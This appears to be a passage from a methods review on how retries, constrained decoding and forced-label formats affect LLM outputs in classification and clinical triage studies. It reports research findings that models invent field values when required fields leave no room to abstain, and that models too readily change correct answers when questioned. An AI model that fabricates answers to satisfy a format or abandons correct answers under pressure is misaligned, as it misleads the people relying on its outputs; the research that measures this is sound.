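Resending the request worked here because most of the failures were incidental. In a third condition, where the same prompt got only one attempt, 21 of 90 runs gave no usable output. In 15 of those, the program had imported a standard Python module that the safety rules banned. The model uses that module in only some drafts, so a new draft often avoids it. The unreadable replies in *ScopeBench* were apparently not incidental.

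Necula's messages also deliberately gave little detail, and more detailed ones may work better. In a small test of rule drafting, Handschuh and colleagues found that an ordinary message led to repairs in 5 of 10 drafts at the first request, while a message that named the fix led to repairs in all 10. In Verma's Haiku results, too, most of the length violations disappeared once the messages mentioned length. For a classification study, "Your reply contained two labels; choose one" is probably a better message than "Invalid output", but it also pushes the model more strongly towards giving an answer.

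In Necula's counts, 114 of the 144 outputs that passed the mechanical checks on the first attempt were exactly correct (79%), compared with 24 of the 33 that passed after a retry (73%). These numbers are too small to establish that answers after a retry are worse. Passing the checks did not guarantee a correct answer, since 9 of the 33 recovered outputs were wrong. Over all runs, between a fifth and a quarter of usable outputs were wrong in both conditions.

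The retries account for only part of the improvement. The number of correct answers out of 90 rose from 46 with a single attempt to 69 when three were allowed, and Necula attributes this rise to the extra attempts. But retried runs produced only 14 of the 69 correct answers in one three-attempt condition and 10 in the other. First attempts produced the other 55 and 59, using the same prompt that produced 46 in the single-attempt condition. So the retries added about 16 and 11 percentage points, and the rest of the 26-point gain looks like ordinary variation between runs. Researchers can avoid this problem by applying every retry rule to the same set of first replies.

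A bigger source of error appeared in an earlier round of the experiment, where the scoring program required a particular field name in rankings and a particular way of writing units, but the prompt mentioned neither. With error messages and three attempts, the model scored 48 out of 90. When Necula stated both requirements in the prompt, it scored 69. Rescoring the old answers with a more tolerant rule for the field name raised their score to 67, so nearly all the additional correct answers were already in the old replies. More retries would not have helped, because the program marked these replies wrong without triggering a retry.

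### Right answers that a retry spoils

A retry can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) measured how often this happens. Seven models wrote queries to answer 210 questions from UniProt, a protein database, three times each. An automatic checker compared each query with an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in the database and how they relate. If a query seemed to conflict with the ontology, the model got one retry.

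The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count the wrong answers that a retry fixed and the right answers that it corrupted. A retry that produced no answer counted as wrong. They tried ontologies from several sources, including some that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote:

| What triggered the retry | Flagged wrong answers fixed | Flagged right answers corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Published ontology, specific message | 28.3% | 1.0% |
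| Published ontology, "Please re-check your answer" | 20.2% | 0.2% |
| Ontology derived from the data | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude's ontology, first version | 11.4% | 24.2% |
| Claude's ontology, third version | 30.8% | 6.0% |

These percentages are shares of the flagged answers, so the overall effect also depends on how many right and wrong answers the checker flags. The published ontology flagged 18.9% of wrong answers and 16.8% of right ones. In a set of 1,000 answers, 250 of them wrong, retries with the specific message would fix about 13 answers and corrupt about one. The first version of Claude's ontology flagged fewer answers, 6.7% of the wrong ones and 3.2% of the right ones, but its retries would fix about two and corrupt about six. A study that reported only how many wrong answers its retries fixed would make both rules look useful.

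The specific message fixed more wrong answers than the generic one, but it also corrupted more right ones. The net difference in accuracy was 0.2 percentage points per flagged answer, with an interval from −3.2 to 3.1, which fits Necula's result. Orzechowski and colleagues also had each model judge its own answers. This caught more wrong answers than the published ontology did, but the retries that followed corrupted more answers than they fixed, so models seem too willing to change an answer when questioned.

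The answers in this experiment were readable, but the checker flagged them as possibly wrong. A rule that retries only undefined outputs can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as can a rule that reruns "unclear" answers. Suppose the reply to the paperclip note is the correct {"label": "Yes"} inside a code fence. A strict parser rejects it, the model tries again and answers "No", and the final data contain no trace of the change. Re-reading the stored reply with a tolerant parser before retrying removes the risk in this case.

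### What a higher cap buys

Most software that retries stops after a few attempts, usually without a stated reason for the limit. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) tested six programming set-ups with three inexpensive models. Each set-up generated code or tests, checked the result, and returned any errors to the model for repair up to ten times. The researchers recorded the share of tasks completed after each repair.

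Nearly all the improvement came in the first three or four repairs. In the simplest set-up, a plain chat that wrote software tests, the completion rate rose by an average of 267% with the first repair and 92% with the second. The third and fourth added 12% and 13%, the fifth 6%, and later ones 2% or less. A tool that translates code between programming languages gained 32% from the first repair and at most 1.5% from each later one. Kiecker and colleagues did not repeat every run, so small differences between late steps may be noise, but the general pattern was the same for all three models.

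The first repair can look impressive simply because the original prompt was poor. In one version of a tool, the prompt included the tests that the code had to pass, and the first repair raised the completion rate by 5%. In the other version, the model received information about the tests only through error messages, and the first repair raised the rate by 871%. Retries would probably look just as valuable with a clinical prompt that doesn't list the allowed labels.

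A program that passes its tests is usually right, so more repairs in these loops mostly mean more correct programs, whereas passing a label parser shows only that a reply is readable. In a clinical study, the same flattening curve would mean that the team had run out of undefined outputs to convert, however accurate the labels were.

Verma's results suggest that three attempts can still be too few if the error messages reveal one fault at a time. Stopping Haiku 4.5 after its third attempt would have left 144 cases without a valid output, and the fourth attempt cut that to 24. In 23 of those 24, the model had received only one message about the length limit before its attempts ran out. Checking for every fault at once would use fewer queries than raising the cap. Handschuh and colleagues suggest also stopping early when the same error message comes back twice. That would save queries on cases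 that retries won't fix, such as the ones *ScopeBench* failed to recover.

### Asking the model to read its own reply

All the retries so far repeat the original request. A retry can instead show the model its first reply and ask only for the final answer, which Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) call answer regeneration in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*. The second query contains the original question, the whole first reply including its reasoning, and the word "Answer:". The model runs with its reasoning mode off. On multiple-choice questions, the software then picks the option letter with the highest probability, so it always gets a label.

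Regeneration was tested on five open-weight reasoning models using MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions. It raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 5.0 percentage points over the best of five hand-written extraction rules for each model. The choice of extraction rule mattered much more. On a harder version of the test, Qwen3-32B scored from 15% with the strictest rule to 72% with the best one, and 77% with regeneration.

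Part of this gain comes from extracting the model's original answer more accurately. The team took 300 cases in which the rule and the regenerated answer disagreed, and labelled by hand the answer each reply gave. Regeneration matched these labels much more often than the rule did. When the much smaller Gemma 3 1B extracted answers from Qwen3-32B's replies, accuracy was 86.9%, against 87.1% when Qwen3-32B processed its own. A model with one billion parameters could hardly have solved the questions that well itself, so it must mostly have been extracting the answers already in the replies.

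But the model reading the replies sometimes seems to contribute its own answer. One of the weaker models, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, scored 68.8% when it read its own replies and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B read them. The stronger reader may have understood muddled reasoning better or corrected some mistakes; the scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Regeneration also produced answers for the 3% to 7% of first replies that broke off mid-reasoning, even when the reasoning contained no stated answer. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a regenerated answer can also contradict one the first reply stated explicitly.

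For clinical labels, regeneration can therefore turn an abstention into a Yes or No that the first reply never gave, just as extraction by a second model can. Allowing a third option such as "no answer given" would reduce that risk. Jo and colleagues recommend that a model extract the answers from its own replies, so that the score reflects only that model's performance. That seems right for studies of diagnostic accuracy too.

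### From code and quizzes to clinical notes

None of these experiments used patient records or compared retry rules on a diagnostic label, but some of their findings should still apply to clinical data. Formatting errors, such as a code fence around a label, have little to do with the label's subject, so a clinical team can expect corrective re-prompts to fix most of them and a tolerant parser to fix many without querying the model again. Each extra attempt is also likely to help less than the one before, since the easiest cases are resolved first whatever the subject.

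The success rates shouldn't be carried over to clinical data because they depend on the mix of failures. Emergency department notes may produce more abstentions and refusals than questions about European unemployment. These studies also can't be used to predict the accuracy of recovered clinical labels. Necula's 73% comes from 33 programs whose errors were mostly unrelated to the difficulty of the question. If clinical failures come mainly from ambiguous notes, as in the example of the thousand patients, the recovered labels could be much less accurate.

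Researchers could test retry rules directly by querying a model once on a large set of labelled notes, keeping every undefined output, and applying several rules to the same failures: tolerant re-reading, identical resubmission, a corrective re-prompt and regeneration. They would then score the recovered labels separately from the rest. The main obstacle is the number of notes needed. Telling 70% accuracy from 50% takes roughly 90 recovered labels per rule, by a standard calculation for two independent groups. If 5% of replies are undefined and all of them yield a label, the experiment needs about 1,800 notes, and more if some failures never recover.

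## Forced labels and free-form answers: how they differ and what experiments found

A team can try to prevent undefined outputs instead of retrying after them. An instruction such as "Answer only with Yes or No" makes format failures rarer, and a decoder that blocks every token outside the allowed labels makes most of them impossible. Both methods produce forced outputs, which are answers restricted to a fixed set of labels or a fixed structure. A free-form output is unrestricted text that a parser, a person or a second model later turns into a label.

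### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding starts from a description of every acceptable reply, such as a list of labels or a JSON structure. The software then repeats four steps until the reply is complete:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software works out which tokens could continue the text so far towards an acceptable reply.
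3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and the decoder picks a token.

In the earlier paperclip example at temperature 1, masking removes "The" and raises "Yes" from 24% to 73% and "No" from 9% to 27%. If the reply always ends after a one-word label, retrying until the reply is valid gives the same probabilities. With longer labels, masking and retrying can give different probabilities.

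### When masking and retrying disagree

Suppose a model is labeling biopsy reports, and the allowed labels are "likely benign" and "malignant". For one report, the model's first token is "likely" with probability 0.6 and "malignant" with probability 0.4. After "likely", the next token is "malignant" with probability 0.8 and "benign" with probability 0.2, but "likely malignant" isn't an allowed label.

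| Procedure | Likely benign | Malignant | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, strict parser | 12% | 40% | 48% |
| Retries without a cap | 23% | 77% | 0% |
| Masking | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| One query, parser that reads "likely malignant" as "malignant" | 12% | 88% | 0% |

Retrying discards each "likely malignant" reply as a whole, so "likely benign" is the recorded label 12 times out of 52. Masking allows "likely" because an acceptable label begins with it, but once the decoder has picked that word it can't go back, and "benign" is the only word allowed next. All the probability of "likely malignant" therefore goes to "likely benign", and masking records a benign label 60% of the time even though 88% of the model's replies indicated malignancy. At temperature 0, masking always gives "likely benign", while a retry rule would get "likely malignant" every time and never reach an acceptable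 label.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) defines α as the share of probability that falls on allowed tokens at each step. Masking divides a reply's ordinary probability by the product of the α values over its steps. This gives 0.12 / (1 × 0.2) = 0.6 for "likely benign" and 0.4 / 1 = 0.4 for "malignant". Retrying, a form of rejection sampling, divides the probability of every valid reply by the same number, here 0.52. The two methods agree only if the product of the α values is the same for every allowed label.

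This can happen even when the model has no strong preference for a forbidden answer. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) uses a model that writes three random binary digits, under the rule that exactly one must be a 1. Retrying produces 001, 010 and 100 a third of the time each. Masking produces 100 half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, because the decoder is equally likely to start with 0 or 1, even though two valid strings start with 0 and only one starts with 1.

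With a short list of labels, researchers can avoid the problem by computing the probability of each complete label and dividing it by the sum for all the labels. For the biopsy report, this gives 23% and 77% without any retries. For longer structures, *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) lets the model write freely, records each beginning that turns out to be invalid, and excludes it from later draws. This produces the same distribution of outputs as retrying, with fewer wasted queries.

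### Does a required format lower accuracy?

The claim that it does goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They gave five then-current models three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with nine prompt variations for each. The models answered in ordinary text, in a format requested in the prompt, or in "JSON mode", a provider setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. The table shows accuracy on two of the tasks. Last Letter is a reasoning task where the model joins the last letters of four names, and DDXPlus is a classification task where it picks one of 49 diseases for a patient profile.

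| Task | Model | Text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Letter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Last Letter | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Last Letter | Llama 3 8B | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| DDXPlus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1% | 55.5% | 51.9% |
| DDXPlus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |
| DDXPlus | Llama 3 8B | 12.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |

Format restrictions mostly hurt performance on reasoning tasks but improved it on diagnosis. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevents some selection errors in classification. Unreadable replies can't explain the losses in reasoning, since only 0.15% of Llama's replies were unreadable when it was asked for JSON on the Last Letter task. A simpler explanation for GPT-3.5's losses in JSON mode is that every reply gave the answer before the reasoning.

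The reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean* (November 2024), came from .txt, a company that sells software for structured generation. Kurt objected that the prompts differed between conditions. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt also rescored a set of stored text replies to Last Letter. Accuracy was 35% with a strict parser, 57% with the second model that Tam and colleagues had used as a parser, and 61% with a tolerant hand-written parser.

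Kurt then ran Llama 3 8B on Last Letter with one well-specified JSON prompt and got 73% without masking and 77% with it. The difference is about six answers out of 150, too few to show that masking helps. The criticism of the prompts is stronger than the evidence for a benefit, and it leads to the right experiment, which is to keep the prompt fixed and change only whether masking is used.

In *The Format Tax* (April 2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick did this on a larger scale. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial ones on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. Each model answered freely, then with a prompt that requested JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, then with the same prompt plus masking. If a reply broke the format, they still looked for an answer in it, so formatting errors alone didn't lower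 the score.

For the open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6 points. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present with the request alone. Masking raised the share of replies in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2% without raising accuracy.

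Lee and colleagues link the loss to shortened reasoning. In 71% of about 110,000 paired replies, the structured reply was shorter than the free-form one, and correct answers most often became wrong where length changed most. Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with masked JSON, but masked XML cut its mathematics accuracy by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem.

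Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (October 2026) argued in *Constrained Decoding* that masking does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same, and proved it under stated conditions. Let P be the probability that one ordinary query gives the correct answer in the accepted format. Masking changes this probability to P/Z, where Z is the product of the α values on the way to that answer. Z can't be more than 1, so masked accuracy can't be lower than P.

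The proof holds only if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer are the same, and the mask permits the correct answer in every form the scorer would accept. It also compares masking with a single unmasked query, which is a weak baseline for a study that would otherwise retry. If the biopsy in the example is malignant, masking is right 40% of the time, the same as one query with a strict parser, while retrying is right 77% of the time. The tolerant parser is right 88% of the time, but the proof doesn't cover that comparison because the parser accepts "likely malignant", which the mask forbids. If the biopsy is benign, masking is right 60% of the time and retrying 23%.

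Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and letter puzzles. They distinguished masks that enforce only the format from masks that also rule out impossible answers. On Last Letter, when the models reasoned freely and then wrote a short JSON answer, a format-only mask added at most 1.2 points for nine of ten models. A mask that also required exactly four letters added more, up to 17.4 points for Llama 3 8B.

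Some of the larger gains from masking come from strict scoring. When Gemma 2 9B wrote its reasoning inside JSON on school mathematics problems, masking raised its accuracy from 0% to 86.7%. The parser rejected any JSON inside a code fence and could read only 0.2% of the unmasked replies. Verma's retries showed that a more tolerant parser can recover many such replies without a mask.

Their small test on film reviews is closer to clinical labelling. The prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative", and a mask that allowed only those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points in four models. When the mask instead allowed only synonyms such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The words in the mask should therefore match the words in the prompt.

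Lee and Nguyen and their colleagues agree that asking a model to reason inside a structure lowers performance most, and that masking has little effect by comparison. They disagree on whether masking causes a small loss or a gain. Differences in scoring probably explain much of this disagreement, since Lee and colleagues recovered answers from badly formatted replies, while Nguyen and colleagues counted such replies as wrong.

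*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), however, reports the opposite pattern for three models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while masking lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested eleven models and found that masking often helped base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, but often hurt instruction-tuned models on generation tasks. A clinical team can't assume that its model will behave like the average, but it could detect a loss as large as Llama's by running the same prompt with and without the mask on a few hundred labelled notes.

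### Helped and hindered cases in classification

Most of this evidence concerns reasoning. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) tested classification directly in November 2026. They had eleven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, label texts without examples or prior reasoning. The five datasets were Banking77 (77 kinds of bank query), CLINC150 (151 kinds of request), FEVER (whether evidence supports a claim), SST-5 (five levels of sentiment) and 20 Newsgroups (discussion topics).

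Cook and Song compared masked and unmasked replies to the same texts. Masking "helped" if it turned a wrong or unreadable answer into a correct one, and "hindered" if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Each cell below gives the percentage of cases helped, then the percentage hindered.

| Model and format | Banking77 | CLINC150 | FEVER | SST-5 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, plain text | 1.7 / 11.6 | 3.0 / 6.1 | 1.1 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
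| Llama 3.2 1B, JSON | 4.2 / 20.1 | 18.2 / 8.6 | 32.3 / 35.9 | 11.2 / 24.8 | 3.9 / 3.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, plain text | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, JSON | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.9 | 1.0 / 7.6 | 3.4 / 5.3 | 1.2 / 2.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, plain text | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, JSON | 0.8 / 1.1 | 0.9 / 3.3 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 7.5 / 8.9 | 1.3 / 2.4 |
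| Gemma 4 31B, plain text | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, JSON | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 1.5 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.2 |

Masking lowered the smallest model's accuracy on Banking77 by about 10 points in plain text and 16 in JSON. For the eight models with roughly 4 billion parameters or more, no plain-text figure in the full results exceeds 0.4%. Those models nearly always wrote a readable label without the mask, so it had almost nothing to correct.

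A study should count helped and hindered cases separately, because two runs with nearly equal accuracy can disagree about many individual patients. In the JSON results, masking lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on FEVER by less than 4 points but changed whether the answer was right in 68% of cases. For Qwen3 14B on SST-5, accuracy fell by 1.4 points, but one case in six changed between right and wrong.

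The hindered cases are consistent with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. Cook and Song always took the most probable token, so if the unmasked reply is exactly an allowed label, masking blocks none of its tokens and the result is the same, apart from rounding differences. In a hindered case, the unmasked reply must therefore have been a correct answer in some other form, such as a bulleted label or one preceded by "Answer:", which the tolerant parser read but the mask blocked.

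Cook and Song also scored each complete label by its total probability, which approximates the odds that retrying would give. Excluding the two Llama models, average plain-text accuracy was 72.3% with both this method and step-by-step masking, so the reversal in the biopsy example is evidently uncommon with ordinary label lists. With Llama 3.2 1B in JSON, accuracy was 22.8% with masking and 11.0% with whole-label scoring, so staying closer to the model's own odds doesn't always produce better labels. Replacing the labels with single letters would remove shared openings, such as the "very" in "very positive" and "very negative", but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average.

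These results come from public English datasets, with one prompt for each method and dataset. They are good evidence that masking a short plain-text label is nearly harmless for mid-sized and large models. They don't cover ambiguous clinical notes, where, without masking, the model may give an answer that isn't on the list.

### What forcing removes and what it hides

Masking prevents code fences, misspelled labels, labels outside the list and explanations where the parser expects one word. Time-outs, refusals by the provider's filter and replies cut off at the length limit can still occur. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that a model writing JSON under masking can produce endless spaces, because JSON permits them.

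Masking also removes abstentions and hedges, unless the list includes a label for them. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured this effect with unanswerable questions. In one task, thirteen models had to describe the public reaction to a social media post given only the number of likes and replies, so any description was an invention. The models answered in prose, in JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option, or in JSON with required fields and no such option.

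| Model | Invented an answer in prose | With the option | With required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 wrote in its prose answers that it had no evidence, but it filled in the required fields in all 40 trials. Haiku's rate was 0% because it broke the format every time, explaining why it couldn't fill in the fields. Opus did the same in most of its replies when the fields were required. A strict parser would classify these replies as undefined, and a retry demanding "only the JSON object" would push the model to replace its honest explanation with invented values.

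An extra option doesn't always solve the problem. Usman also ran five open-weight models with masking and allowed "insufficient evidence" as a value, but none of them ever chose it for the sentiment field. An instruction not to infer sentiment made no difference to four of six models when the fields were required. A clinical team that adds "unclear" to its list should therefore test it on notes that lack the relevant passage.

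Usman's questions were designed to be unanswerable, while most clinical notes contain at least some evidence. In a second task on customer calls, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every field correctly when they had the transcript. Forcing a label is risky mainly when the evidence in a note is missing or thin, as in the 200 ambiguous notes among the thousand patients. Forced labels for those patients would look just like the labels for the 800 clear notes, and the study would report no undefined outputs.

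Some abstentions are worth re-examining. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) uses a follow-up prompt that tells the model to reconsider its "Unknown" and choose one of the original options. A different follow-up asks the model whether the question was too hard or the information was insufficient. This is the better starting point for a clinical study, because forcing a choice makes sense only if the note contains the answer. The model's explanation may be wrong, though, so a person should check a sample against the notes.

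When a provider makes token probabilities available, they can recover some of the information lost by forcing a label. In the biopsy example, only 20% of the probability after "likely" fell on an allowed token, so a program could flag the report. Cook and Song found that scores based on token probabilities separated right labels from wrong ones better than the models' stated confidence or confidence estimated from repeated sampling. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the token-probability scores averaged 0.74 to 0.77, while the other measures averaged 0.57 to 0.66.

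### Reasoning before the label

A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the label can't change it. In JSON output, {"label": "No", "reason": "..."} commits the model to a label before it has written any reasoning, while {"reason": "...", "label": "No"} lets it work through the note first. In Tam and colleagues' JSON mode, models often put the label first, and their reasoning scores fell sharply.

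Putting the reasoning field first isn't always enough, because the model still has to reason inside the structure. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that this burdens small models most, since they must keep track of quotation marks and field names while writing out intermediate results. The October results support this. On Last Letter with masking, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned freely and then wrote a short JSON answer. The gap was smaller for the newer Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 88.9% and 92.8%, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON.

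An earlier paper from the same group, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), introduced this switch from free to masked text within a single reply. The mask takes effect only when the model produces a trigger token, and in the October experiments it added fewer than 15 tokens per reply. A team can also let the model answer one query freely, then use a second query to convert that answer to the required format. Lee and colleagues compared two queries with a single structured reply across 72 combinations of model, task and format. Using two queries significantly improved results in 42 combinations and worsened them in 2. Turning on the model's hidden reasoning improved results in 43 but worsened them in 11.

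With either method, the final step can still turn an abstention into a Yes or No, as answer regeneration can. But if the team stores the free reasoning along with the label, anyone who reads that reasoning can see that the model abstained.

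## Forced and free-form answers in clinical tasks

In 2026 two research groups drew different conclusions about the safety of medical chatbots, partly because they asked for answers in different ways. The dispute began with a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers that January. The test required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters. Every reply contained one, and the researchers never re-prompted it, so undefined outputs and retries can't have affected the result. The answer format may have.

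### The test of ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) studied triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. They used 60 vignettes (short patient cases) covering 30 scenarios. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. They collected 960 replies by submitting each vignette under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, barriers such as lack of insurance, and misleading remarks such as a friend's assurance that the problem was nothing serious.

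The prompt, written in a patient's voice, required exactly three items:

- an explanation in plain language, up to 150 words
- one triage letter: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency room now)
- a confidence score from 0% to 100%

The model had to choose a letter even when it would normally ask clarifying questions, so it could not abstain. It did at least give its explanation before the letter.

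Three physicians set the correct levels. For half the vignettes they accepted two adjacent levels, and of the other 30 only four were emergencies. These four described an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, each with and without findings. ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D in 33 of 64 replies, which is the headline figure of 52% under-triage. The study's supplementary tables give the results by case:

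| Emergency | With findings | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 under-triaged | 15 of 16 |
| DKA | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, aortic dissection (added later) | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. On DKA alone the rate was 16%, so the 52% mostly describes one condition.

Before publication, a reviewer suggested letting the model answer openly and then mapping its answers to the four levels, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that requiring a letter answer makes the coding reproducible and leaves less room for subjective interpretation afterwards. They had tried no other prompts. They kept the format but acknowledged in the paper that it doesn't capture the hedged advice an open question might produce. OpenAI told Pulse, a news site for British doctors, that the study did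 not reflect how people typically use the service.

### The critique and its asthma experiment

Less than three weeks after publication, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera posted a paper arguing that the evaluation format, not the models' capability, caused the failures. The October revision, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), adds a larger experiment and withdraws the general claim that natural conversation corrects triage failures.

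The original experiment tested five models on 17 scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. Accuracy was 63.6% when the models received exam-style instructions and had to answer with a letter, and 70.1% when they received a patient-style message and answered freely. The change varied widely by model, from a gain of about 15 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a loss of about half a point for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The free-form condition also dropped the exam-style system prompt, so the 6.4-point average gain can't be attributed to the answer format alone.

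A follow-up on a single asthma case isolated the format better. Each cell shows how often the model recommended emergency care, which was the correct answer:

| Model | Forced letter | Free text | Full exam-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 12 of 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
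| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the five models always got a case right when they could answer freely, but usually got it wrong when they had to choose a letter. In a smaller test, a word limit, a ban on clarifying questions and an instruction to use only the information supplied made little difference by themselves. Gemini 3 Flash's score of 55% is based on 22 replies and excludes three others. Counting those three as errors would lower it to 48%.

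These are 25 repetitions of one case, however, and the original study's prompts gave a different pattern. The critics ran the symptom-only asthma and DKA vignettes with the original wording under all 16 conditions, still forcing a letter answer. This time GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 32 replies. Claude Opus 4.6, which had made no errors on the critics' own asthma case, chose it in only 16. Whether forcing a letter harms a particular model evidently depends on the details of the case.

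### The same sixty cases in four formats

For the larger experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the original 60 vignettes to six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original wording or a version rewritten as a patient would naturally put it, and asked for a letter or free text. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight of them. The last column covers only the four emergency vignettes.

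| Wording | Answer | Accuracy | Under-triage of emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Explanation, letter and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

With the patient's language, the direction reversed, with forced letter answers 5.7 points more accurate than free text and emergency under-triage less than half as common. With the original wording, removing the answer format barely changed accuracy. The significance tests treat replies to the same case as independent, so the p-value of about 0.0001 overstates the certainty of the 5.7-point difference. Switching from the original prompt to the patient's language with free text lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for Claude Opus and 7.5 for GPT-5.3 Instant, but changed it by less than one point for GPT-5.4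 and both Gemini models.

Software could read the letters directly. For free text, two language models served as the parser by judging each reply and assigning it a letter. They were told to score the main recommendation and ignore contingencies, and they gave a C to every free-text reply they counted as a missed emergency.

The symptom-only DKA case shows the effect of this rule. Typical replies told the patient that this looked like DKA and that they should check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judges generally scored these replies as C. When the same message required a single-letter answer, all 12 replies were D.

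In a keyword search of the 720 free-text replies, 60% made more urgent care conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% contained a question for the patient. Under a strict reading, many of these replies would count as undefined outputs because they contain two labels joined by a condition. Re-prompting for a single letter would produce one without supplying the missing information, such as a glucose reading.

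Some of the variation comes from the judges alone. Among the free-text replies to the original wording of the symptom-only DKA case, one judge found an emergency recommendation in 1 of 6 and the other in 5 of 6. Across the four emergency vignettes in that condition, one judge put under-triage at 46% and the other at 25%, and the 35.4% in the table is their average. Both judges read the same stored replies, so this 21-point difference is entirely a parser effect. In the patient-language condition, which had twice as many replies, the judges were closer, at 54% and 46%.

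The gap between 50.0% and 20.8% is harder to interpret because the free-text answers and the letters came from separate queries. The models may have given different advice, or the judges may have scored similar advice as less urgent. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could ask the models for an explanation and a letter in one reply, then have clinicians assign a level from the explanation without seeing the letter.

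### How far the critique reaches

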